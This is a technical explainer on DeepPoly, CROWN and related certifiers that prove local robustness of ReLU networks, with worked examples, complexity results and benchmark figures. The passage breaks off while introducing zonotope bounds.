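# DeepPoly and related neural network certifiers, and why their bounds are not monotone in the input region

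## Proving that a network behaves the same on a whole set of inputs

Neural network certification is a branch of formal verification that aims to prove, by calculation, that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a set. The set is usually a small neighbourhood of one example, such as all images whose pixels each differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. Researchers want such proofs because small changes to an input can easily make a network give a wrong answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

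A certifier is an algorithm that attempts these proofs. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced the certifier DeepPoly. Like CROWN and the certifiers based on zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope), it is fast because it calculates with an approximation of the network.

Certifiers of this kind try to prove that a small change to a picture leaves its classification unchanged, not that the network recognises dogs. The first property is much easier to state mathematically. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that someone who could do so would probably not need the network.

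### Networks, regions and margins

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer maps a vector $x$ to $f(Ax + b)$, where $A$ is a weight matrix, $b$ is a bias vector and $f$ is an activation function. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and the output layer normally has no activation function. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case it returns the input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and the number of pieces can be enormous.

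A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Write $N(x)_k$ for the output of class $k$ on input $x$. If $k$ is the right class and $j$ a rival, the margin of $k$ over $j$ is

$$N(x)_k - N(x)_j .$$

The input region $X$ is the set of inputs the proof must cover. It is usually a box in which each coordinate can differ from that of a chosen input by at most $\varepsilon$. The network is locally robust on $X$ if every margin of the right class is positive at every point of $X$. With $r$ classes, this means proving $r-1$ inequalities. A point of $X$ that the network assigns to another class is an adversarial example, and a single one disproves robustness.

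### Why neither testing nor exact calculation is enough

Running a network on sample points can disprove robustness but cannot prove it. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. Singh and colleagues note that even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ images to try, or about $10^{236}$. Checking only the corners of the box does not work either, because the worst point may lie at a kink inside it. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$, is 1 at both ends of $[-1, 1]$ but 0 in the middle. Adversarial attacks search for bad points more effectively than random sampling, often by following gradients, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

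In principle, checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs gives an exact answer. The network is linear under each combination, so linear programming can efficiently decide whether any point of the region violates the property. But $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so naive enumeration could require checking about $10^{90}$ cases per network. The Reluplex algorithm splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and many ReLUs never need splitting. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

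No refinement of this sort is likely to remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in their proof. The original argument for membership in NP guessed a violating input and then checked it, without showing that such an input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece of each ReLU is active and solve the rest with linear programming. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, but is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

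*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is hard by turning 3SAT into a question about a network's largest output. 3SAT is the standard hard problem of choosing true or false for each variable so as to satisfy $m$ clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. When every input is 0 or 1, three of the ReLUs add 1/3 for each condition that holds and the fourth subtracts any excess over 1/3, so a satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. Rounding fractional inputs to the nearest 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the largest output over the input box is $(m - u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves unsatisfied. A fast way to decide whether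 the output always stays below $m/3$ would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

Soltanalian proved that adding random noise to every weight and bias does not remove the worst-case hardness, under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP problems efficiently. The hardness therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary picks before the noise is added, so it does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

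*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a 2025 paper, proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, then, no fast certifier can guarantee bounds within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI might soon settle it.

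### Sound approximation

A certifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so a useful certifier must also succeed often. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs a search that takes exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one replaces that search with a polynomial-time relaxation. DeepPoly is sound but incomplete. When it fails to prove a property, the property may be false, or it may be true and the approximation too coarse to show it.

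Soundness also depends on the kind of arithmetic assumed. Singh and colleagues criticise Reluplex as unsound for floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that networks compute with, and designed DeepPoly to allow for rounding.

DeepPoly is based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s for analysing computer programs. The analysis runs a program on an abstract element, which is a description of many inputs at once. An abstract element $a$ stands for a set of concrete values, written $\gamma(a)$. For instance, the interval $[0, 2]$ stands for all real numbers from 0 to 2.

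For each operation $f$ in the network, the analysis also needs a rule that turns a description of the operation's inputs into a description of its outputs. This rule is an abstract transformer, written $f^{\#}$. It is sound when

$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^{\#}(a)) \quad \text{for every abstract element } a .$$

In other words, applying the real operation to any value that $a$ allows gives a result in the set that the new description allows. This set is called an over-approximation because it may also contain values that no input produces.

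A composition of sound transformers is sound. If the first layer's description contains every value that layer can produce, and the second transformer is sound, then the second description contains every value the second layer can produce, and so on up to the output. The certifier then checks the margin on the final description, which over-approximates the set of real outputs. If the margin is positive throughout the over-approximation, it is positive on every real output, and the proof is finished. If the margin is negative at some point, the result is inconclusive, because the network may not produce that point for any input in the set.

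How many extra points the analysis includes depends on its abstract domain, the kind of description it allows. Intervals are the simplest domain in common use for networks. Zonotopes and general polytopes take more computation but can represent relations between neurons, which intervals cannot.

### Interval arithmetic on a small network

Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound and computes them layer by layer. It needs three rules:

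$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\; b+d]$$

$$[a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\; b-c]$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}([a,b]) = [\max(0,a),\; \max(0,b)]$$

Each rule is exact when its operands vary independently. The subtraction rule pairs the smallest value of one operand with the largest value of the other, which is exact only if both values can occur together.

Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in $[-1, 1]$, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and two outputs, $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$. The goal is to prove that $x_{11}$ exceeds $x_{12}$ for all these inputs, so that the network always predicts the class of $x_{11}$. The table shows the calculation for each neuron and compares the intervals with the neurons' true ranges.

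| Neuron | Computation | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_5$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_9$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_7)$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
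| $x_{10}$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_8)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $[1, 7]$ | $[1, 5]$ |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| margin | $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $[-1, 7]$ | $[1, 3]$ |

Interval arithmetic first loses precision at $x_7$, where it adds the maximum of $x_5$ to the maximum of $x_6$ and gets an upper bound of 4. But $x_5$ reaches 2 only at the corner $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and $x_6$ reaches 2 only at the corner $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$. No input reaches both maxima, and the sum never exceeds 2.

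That error inflates the upper bounds, but the proof fails because of the last subtraction. To get the lower bound of $-1$, interval arithmetic subtracts the largest value of $x_{12}$, which is 2, from the smallest value of $x_{11}$, which is 1. These two values can't occur together, because $x_{12}$ equals 2 only when $x_{10}$ is 2, and $x_{11}$ equals 1 only when $x_{10}$ is 0. Both outputs depend on $x_{10}$, but their intervals don't record this dependence. For the same reason, interval arithmetic gives $[-1, 1]$ instead of 0 for $x - x$ when $x$ is in $[0, 1]$.

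Even the true ranges of the two outputs, $[1, 5]$ and $[0, 2]$, give only $-1$ as a lower bound on their difference, so tighter intervals would not have helped. Substituting the expressions for the outputs before computing bounds gives $x_{11} - x_{12} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1$. Since $x_9$ is never negative, the margin is at least 1. DeepPoly keeps linear relations between neurons so that it can cancel terms this way, and it proves this bound.

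### From a region to its subsets

Interval arithmetic succeeds on this network if the square is small enough. If both inputs range over $[-r, r]$ instead of $[-1, 1]$, then $x_3$ and $x_4$ lie in $[-2r, 2r]$. The upper bound of $x_{10}$ becomes $2r$ and the lower bound of $x_{11}$ stays at 1, so the lower bound on the margin is $1 - 2r$. The proof therefore succeeds for every $r$ below one half, and the bound improves steadily as the square shrinks. None of the three rules can turn narrower intervals into a wider result, so shrinking the input region never loosens the interval bounds on any network these rules cover.

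If a network is robust on a region, it is robust on every subset, because the subset contains no new points. A proof for the large region is therefore also a proof for the small one, and a complete certifier, given enough time, will always confirm it. A sound but incomplete certifier may verify the large region and still fail when run on the small one. This matters for procedures that call a certifier repeatedly, since they can rely on a similar property. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), for example, assumes a form of monotonicity to prove that its search for certifiable regions converges quickly.

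Soundness, however, only rules out false proofs. It does not guarantee that a certifier will prove any particular true property. A certifier that starts afresh on a smaller region computes a new approximation there and does not reuse the earlier proof. Soundness alone therefore does not guarantee that if DeepPoly proves a network robust on some region, it will also succeed on every region inside it.

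## How DeepPoly bounds a ReLU network

DeepPoly computes a new set of linear bounds for every input region it analyzes. It treats the network as a numbered list of variables, in the order the network computes them. Each hidden neuron has two variables, the weighted sum that enters its ReLU and the ReLU's output. In the small network above, $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_5 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ are the two variables of one neuron.

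For each variable $x_i$, DeepPoly stores two linear expressions in earlier variables, $a_i^{\le}$ and $a_i^{\ge}$, and two numbers, $l_i$ and $u_i$:

$$a_i^{\le}(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; a_i^{\ge}(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad l_i \le x_i \le u_i .$$

The linear expressions record the relations between neurons that interval arithmetic loses. An abstract element represents all combinations of neuron values that satisfy every linear bound. Singh and colleagues require the interval $[l_i, u_i]$ to contain every value that neuron $i$ takes in these combinations, so the numeric bounds add no further constraint. DeepPoly stores them because its ReLU rule needs only $l_i$ and $u_i$, and looking them up takes little computation.

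DeepPoly keeps exactly $2n$ linear bounds for a network with $n$ variables. An analysis that uses general polyhedra has no such limit and can end up with exponentially many bounds, which makes it infeasible for networks with thousands of neurons.

DeepPoly represents affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus a bias, exactly. If $x_i = v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, it uses that expression as both the lower and the upper linear bound. For example, since $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$, it stores $x_5 + x_6 \le x_7 \le x_5 + x_6$. All the imprecision comes from the ReLUs, but it also affects the numeric bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ of later affine variables.

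### Two lines around each ReLU

Let $y$ be the input to a ReLU, and let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper bounds that DeepPoly has proved for $y$, called the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If $u \le 0$, the ReLU always returns 0, and DeepPoly uses 0 as both linear bounds on the output. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU always returns $y$, and DeepPoly uses $y$ for both. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable. The bounds do not determine whether it is active, and no single line matches the ReLU on the whole interval.

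For the upper bound, DeepPoly takes the straight line through the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for } l \le y \le u .$$

The inequality holds because ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line segment joining two of its points. This is also the tightest linear upper bound, because any valid upper line must be at least 0 at $y = l$ and at least $u$ at $y = u$, so it lies on or above this one between those points.

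Unlike the upper bound, the lower bound has no clear best line. Every line $\lambda y$ with lower slope $0 \le \lambda \le 1$ stays below the ReLU, since $\lambda y \le y$ when $y$ is positive and $\lambda y \le 0$ when $y$ is negative. A steep line fits the ReLU well on the positive side and badly on the negative side, and a flat line does the opposite.

Singh and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. At $y = l$ the vertical gap between the two lines is $\lambda |l|$, and at $y = u$ it is $(1-\lambda)u$. The gap changes linearly in between, so the area is the width of the interval times the average of the two end gaps:

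$$A(\lambda) = \frac{u-l}{2}\,\bigl(\lambda |l| + (1-\lambda)\,u\bigr).$$

This is linear in $\lambda$, so one of the two extreme slopes always attains the minimum, and DeepPoly only has to compare

$$A(0) = \frac{u\,(u-l)}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(1) = \frac{|l|\,(u-l)}{2}.$$

The lower line is therefore $y$ when $u > |l|$, and 0 otherwise, including when the areas are equal. With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, for example, the areas are 6 for slope 0 and 2 for slope 1, so DeepPoly takes slope 1. A small change in the pre-activation bounds can move $u$ past $|l|$ and make the slope jump from 0 to 1. This matters when the input region shrinks.

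With slope 1, DeepPoly records $l$, not 0, as the output's numerical lower bound, even though the output of a ReLU is never negative. This is because the line $y$ goes below zero on part of the interval, and the stored numerical bounds have to contain every value that the linear bounds allow.

DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron to stop the number of bounds from growing exponentially. Keeping both lower lines would give a tighter approximation, since together with the upper line they enclose a triangle smaller than either of the areas above. But if $x_5$ and $x_6$ each had two lower bounds, their sum $x_7$ in the next layer would have four, one for each way of combining them. A sum of $p$ such terms would have $2^p$ lower bounds.

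### Back-substitution

DeepPoly still needs the numeric bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ for each weighted sum, because they determine the lines that enclose the next ReLU. It finds them by back-substitution, which rewrites an expression layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain.

Suppose DeepPoly wants a lower bound on $v + \sum_j w_j x_j$. It replaces each $x_j$ with one of that variable's linear bounds, and the sign of the coefficient decides which one. A positive coefficient calls for the lower bound, because making $x_j$ smaller makes the term smaller. A negative coefficient calls for the upper bound, because the term $-x_j$ is smallest when $x_j$ is largest. In symbols,

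$$v + \sum_j w_j x_j \;\ge\; v + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j\, a_j^{\le} + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j\, a_j^{\ge}.$$

The right-hand side is also a linear expression, but in variables from one step earlier. DeepPoly first adds up the coefficients of each variable, which may cancel, and then uses the sign of each total to choose the next replacement. For an upper bound, the two linear bounds swap roles.

At the end, the expression has the form $w \cdot x + v$, where $x$ is the network's input. Its minimum over a box with centre $c$ and half-width $\varepsilon$ needs no search:

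$$\min_x \,(w \cdot x + v) = w \cdot c + v - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| .$$

Each input coordinate takes the value at whichever side of the box lowers the expression. For balls in other norms, the corresponding dual norm of $w$ replaces the sum of absolute values, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes for DeepPoly.

DeepPoly has to work through the network from front to back, because the lines around a ReLU depend on its pre-activation bounds, which depend on the lines around all the ReLUs before it. It therefore runs a separate back-substitution for every neuron that feeds a ReLU, and then one for each margin that must be proved positive.

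Back-substituting a margin produces a linear function of the input, the certification objective. This function never exceeds the true margin on the region, so its minimum there is the certified lower bound. If this bound is positive, DeepPoly has proved the property.

### The running example

This table shows the bounds DeepPoly computes for the network from Singh and colleagues when both inputs are in $[-1, 1]$. The last column repeats the interval-arithmetic results.

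| Neuron | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | DeepPoly numbers | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_5$ | $0$ | $0.5x_3 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $0$ | $0.5x_4 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $[0, 3]$ | $[0, 4]$ |
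| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_9$ | $x_7$ | $x_7$ | $[0, 3]$ | $[0, 4]$ |
| $x_{10}$ | $0$ | $0.5x_8 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $[1, 5.5]$ | $[1, 7]$ |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | $x_{10}$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| margin | $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $[1, 4]$ | $[-1, 7]$ |

Both ReLUs in the first layer have inputs in $[-2, 2]$, so they are unstable. Since $u = |l|$, DeepPoly gives them a lower slope of 0. The upper line is $2(y+2)/4 = 0.5y + 1$.

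The first gain over interval arithmetic is the upper bound of $x_7$. Both coefficients in $x_5 + x_6$ are positive, so DeepPoly substitutes the two upper lines:

$$x_7 \;\le\; (0.5x_3 + 1) + (0.5x_4 + 1) = 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3 .$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel because $x_3$ and $x_4$ change in opposite directions as $x_2$ changes. DeepPoly's bound of 3 is therefore tighter than the interval bound of 4, though still above the true maximum of 2.

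To bound $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$ from below, the sign rule replaces $x_5$, which has a positive coefficient, with its lower bound 0, and $x_6$, which has a negative coefficient, with its upper line. This gives $-0.5x_4 - 1 = -0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1$, whose minimum is $-2$. Since $x_7$ is never negative, its ReLU is exact and $x_9 = x_7$. The ReLU after $x_8$ is unstable, and its lower line again has slope 0.

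DeepPoly then introduces one more variable for the margin $x_{11} - x_{12}$. The numbers stored for the two outputs would again give a lower bound of only $-1$. Back-substitution cancels $x_{10}$ and carries on to the first layer of ReLUs:

$$x_{11} - x_{12} = x_9 + 1 = x_7 + 1 = x_5 + x_6 + 1 \;\ge\; 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 .$$

Only the last step is an approximation. The certification objective here is the constant 1, so the certified lower bound is 1 and the network provably picks the class of $x_{11}$ on the whole square. The bound is exact because the margin equals 1 at $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 0$.

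A network with just two ReLUs is enough to make DeepPoly fail on a true property. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, use the outputs $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2.5)$ on the same square and ask whether $q$ always exceeds $p$. The input to $q$ lies in $[0.5, 4.5]$, so that ReLU is exact. The input to $p$ lies in $[-2, 2]$, and because $p$ has a negative coefficient in $q - p$, DeepPoly replaces it with its upper line:

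$$q - p \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2 + 2.5) - \bigl(0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1\bigr) = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 1.5 .$$

The minimum of this objective is $1.5 - 0.5 - 1.5 = -0.5$, at the corner $x_1 = x_2 = -1$. The true value of $q - p$ at that corner is $0.5$, which is also its minimum on the square. The error of 1 comes from the upper line for $p$, because the input to $p$ at this corner is 0, where that line is furthest from the ReLU. Yang and colleagues used linear programming to tighten the bounds on the inputs and on the unstable neuron. A second run of DeepPoly then gave a lower bound of $0.25$, which completed the proof.

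### Why a positive bound is a proof

DeepPoly's soundness follows by induction on the layers. The first layer's pre-activation bounds are correct because they are the extremes of linear functions over the input region. If a neuron's pre-activation bounds are correct, its two lines enclose the ReLU for every input in the region. If all the lines up to some layer are correct, each replacement in a back-substitution can only lower the expression when DeepPoly computes a lower bound, or raise it when DeepPoly computes an upper bound. The next layer's pre-activation bounds are then correct too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer and finally to the margin. The certifier is sound for any choice of slope from 0 to 1 at each neuron.

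However, the lines are valid only between $l$ and $u$. To the right of $u$, the upper line drops below the ReLU. The lines DeepPoly computes for one region therefore give no guarantee for inputs that push a neuron outside its pre-activation bounds.

To account for floating-point rounding, Singh and colleagues replace every coefficient with a small interval, whose ends they round outwards so that it contains the exact value. If a coefficient's interval contains 0, the sign rule can't be applied, so DeepPoly stops substituting for that variable and uses its numeric bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$ instead. The result is less precise but still sound.

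### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) independently developed CROWN, an algorithm nearly the same as DeepPoly. They introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, a few months before the DeepPoly paper appeared. They started from optimisation rather than abstract interpretation, and wanted to compute how far an input can move before the classification might change. CROWN puts the same upper line over an unstable ReLU as DeepPoly, picks a lower slope of 0 or 1 by the same comparison of areas, and uses the same sign rule to carry bounds back to the input. Zhang and colleagues call the choice of slope adaptive because it varies from neuron to neuron.

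*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places both certifiers in a family that bounds each activation function with one line above and one below, then works through the layers greedily. Fast-Lin, an older member that Zhang and colleagues treat as a special case of CROWN, makes the two lines parallel. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified perturbation per pixel rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, and the average time per image rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the certified perturbation was 26% larger with CROWN.

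*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes DeepPoly as mathematically identical to CROWN, which is true except when $u = |l|$. In that case, CROWN as published takes slope 1 and DeepPoly takes slope 0. Such ties must be rare in trained networks, but the running example has three, at $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_8$. The tie at $x_8$ does not affect the margin, because $x_{10}$ cancels out, but the other two determine whether the proof succeeds. With slope 1 at $x_5$ and $x_6$, the lower bound on $x_7$ becomes $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1$, which can be as low as $-2$. The ReLU after $x_7$ is then unstable, with pre-activation bounds $-2$ and 3, so it also gets slope 1. The certification objective becomes $2x_1 + 1$, so the certified lower bound is $-1$ and the proof fails.

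A small change to the network makes DeepPoly fail in the same way. Adding a bias of $0.01$ to both $x_3$ and $x_4$ makes $u$ slightly larger than $|l|$ at both neurons, so DeepPoly switches to slope 1 and its certified lower bound falls from 1 to $-0.98$, although the true margin is still at least 1. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* identifies this sensitivity as a problem for training with DeepPoly bounds. The minimum-area rule is a heuristic because it minimizes area one neuron at a time, without accounting for how later layers will use the bounds. A choice that is best, or tied for best, by area can therefore be much worse for the margin.

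### What the calculation costs

In a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, moving one expression back across one layer means multiplying its $n$ coefficients by an $n \times n$ weight matrix, which takes about $n^2$ operations. Moving it all the way back to the input takes up to $mn^2$. DeepPoly and CROWN do this for each of the $mn$ neurons, so the total is on the order of $m^2n^3$, the figure Zhang and colleagues give. Running the network once on a single input takes about $mn^2$ operations, so certification takes roughly as much computation as $mn$ ordinary runs. This is a lot for a large network, but far less than checking the $2^{mn}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that an exact method may face.

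The neurons of one layer do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel. Stopping a back-substitution at an intermediate layer and using the numbers stored there also saves time, but it gives looser bounds. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, keeps the full precision and, according to the slides *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, runs significantly faster on most networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, a tool that often runs the DeepPoly analysis several times faster than GPUPoly.

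Stronger verifiers also use the method. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It starts from CROWN's linear bounds, tunes them with gradient ascent, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

### Other activation functions

Back-substitution works with any activation function that can be bounded by one straight line above and another below. The sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. When the interval $[l, u]$ lies on one side of zero, DeepPoly uses the line through the two end points as one bound. For the other bound, and for both bounds when the interval contains zero, it draws a line through one end point with the smaller of the function's slopes at $l$ and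 $u$. For max pooling, which returns the largest of several values, the result is exact if one value's lower bound exceeds all the other values' upper bounds. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the variable with the highest lower bound as the linear lower bound, and the largest upper bound as a constant upper bound. Later work extended the idea to recurrent networks, which multiply two changing quantities and so need planes instead of lines. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose each pair of planes by the volume and surface area of the solid between them, which is similar to the minimum-area rule.

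### The 2019 experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, excluding any that the network already misclassified. Each input region was a box of half-width $\varepsilon$ around an image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They compared DeepPoly with Fast-Lin and two certifiers based on zonotopes: AI², which used general-purpose rules, and DeepZ, which used rules that Singh, Gehr and colleagues had designed for neural networks in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018).

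All four tools ran on a small MNIST network with six hidden layers and 610 hidden units, at six values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most properties. DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's precision and ran up to 2.5 times as fast, so the remaining tests compared only DeepPoly and DeepZ.

DeepPoly's lead over DeepZ was large on fully connected networks with ordinary training. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69% of the images on an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, compared with 46% for DeepZ. On an MNIST network with 4,106 hidden units, it proved 79%, compared with 58%. On three CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it proved 65% against DeepZ's 42%, 53% against 33%, and 84% against 64%. DeepPoly was also faster on all of these networks, by a factor of up to 7. It left fewer neurons unstable on the MNIST networks where Singh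 and colleagues counted them. This helps explain the lead, because tighter bounds in early layers make more of the later ReLUs exact.

The gap was widest on a tanh network with 3,010 hidden units that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images. At $\varepsilon = 0.015$, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties and DeepZ proved 1%. On a similar sigmoid network at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, DeepPoly proved 80% and DeepZ proved 23%.

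Results were more mixed on large convolutional networks. The next table shows the share of images each tool proved robust and its average running time on a 14-core processor.

| Dataset | Hidden units | $\varepsilon$ | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly time | DeepZ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 50 s | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 78% | 79% | 61 s | 7 s |
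| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 43% | 37% | 88 s | 17 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 400 s | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 52% | 50% | 322 s | 39 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 40% | 33% | 331 s | 46 s |

DeepPoly was between 3 and 10 times slower here. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the sparse expressions in convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a few others, because DeepZ exploits this sparsity better. DeepZ also proved slightly more than DeepPoly at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in the table, and at the smaller perturbations on one of the small convolutional networks. This contradicts their statement that DeepPoly is always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks. The differences are tiny, about one image in the table's case, but they show that neither tool's bounds are always at least as good as the other's. All the networks in the table came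 from DiffAI, which trains networks with zonotope bounds, and this may have helped DeepZ.

Rotations needed an extra step, because the set of all rotated versions of an image is not a box. Singh and colleagues used interval arithmetic on the rotation algorithm to find a range for every pixel, and then ran DeepPoly on the resulting box. They took an image of the digit 3, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001, and then allowed any rotation between $-45$ and 65 degrees. The proof failed with a single box for all these angles, because the box contained too many images that are not rotations of the 3. It succeeded when they cut the range into 220 pieces of half a degree and divided each piece into 300 finer slices to compute its box more tightly. Finding the boxes took about two and a half minutes, and the 220 runs of DeepPoly took another five and a half. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*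 describes a later system, DeepG, which works directly with ranges of rotation angles and other geometric parameters and passes the regions it builds to DeepPoly.

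## How tight the bounds are and what tightness costs

DeepPoly is one of many methods that enclose a network in simple bounds. They differ mainly in the shape they put around an unstable ReLU, and a tighter shape usually takes more computation. Below, $y$ is the input to a ReLU, $z$ is its output, and $l$ and $u$ are its pre-activation bounds, with $l < 0 < u$. A convex relaxation replaces the ReLU's graph with a convex set containing it.

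### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval arithmetic encloses the ReLU in a rectangle, $0 \le z \le u$. It stores a centre $c$ and a half-width $r$ for each neuron. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into $Wc + b$ and $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The analysis takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. Papers on training usually call the method interval bound propagation (IBP) or Box.

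DeepZ, the zonotope certifier, writes every neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are variables between $-1$ and 1 that all the neurons share:

$$y = c + \sum_i g_i e_i, \qquad e_i \in [-1, 1].$$

If two neurons depend on the same symbol in opposite directions, the symbol cancels in their sum, just as $x_2$ cancelled in DeepPoly's upper bound on $x_7$. The values that the neurons can take together form a zonotope. Affine layers are exact. At an unstable ReLU, DeepZ uses two parallel lines:

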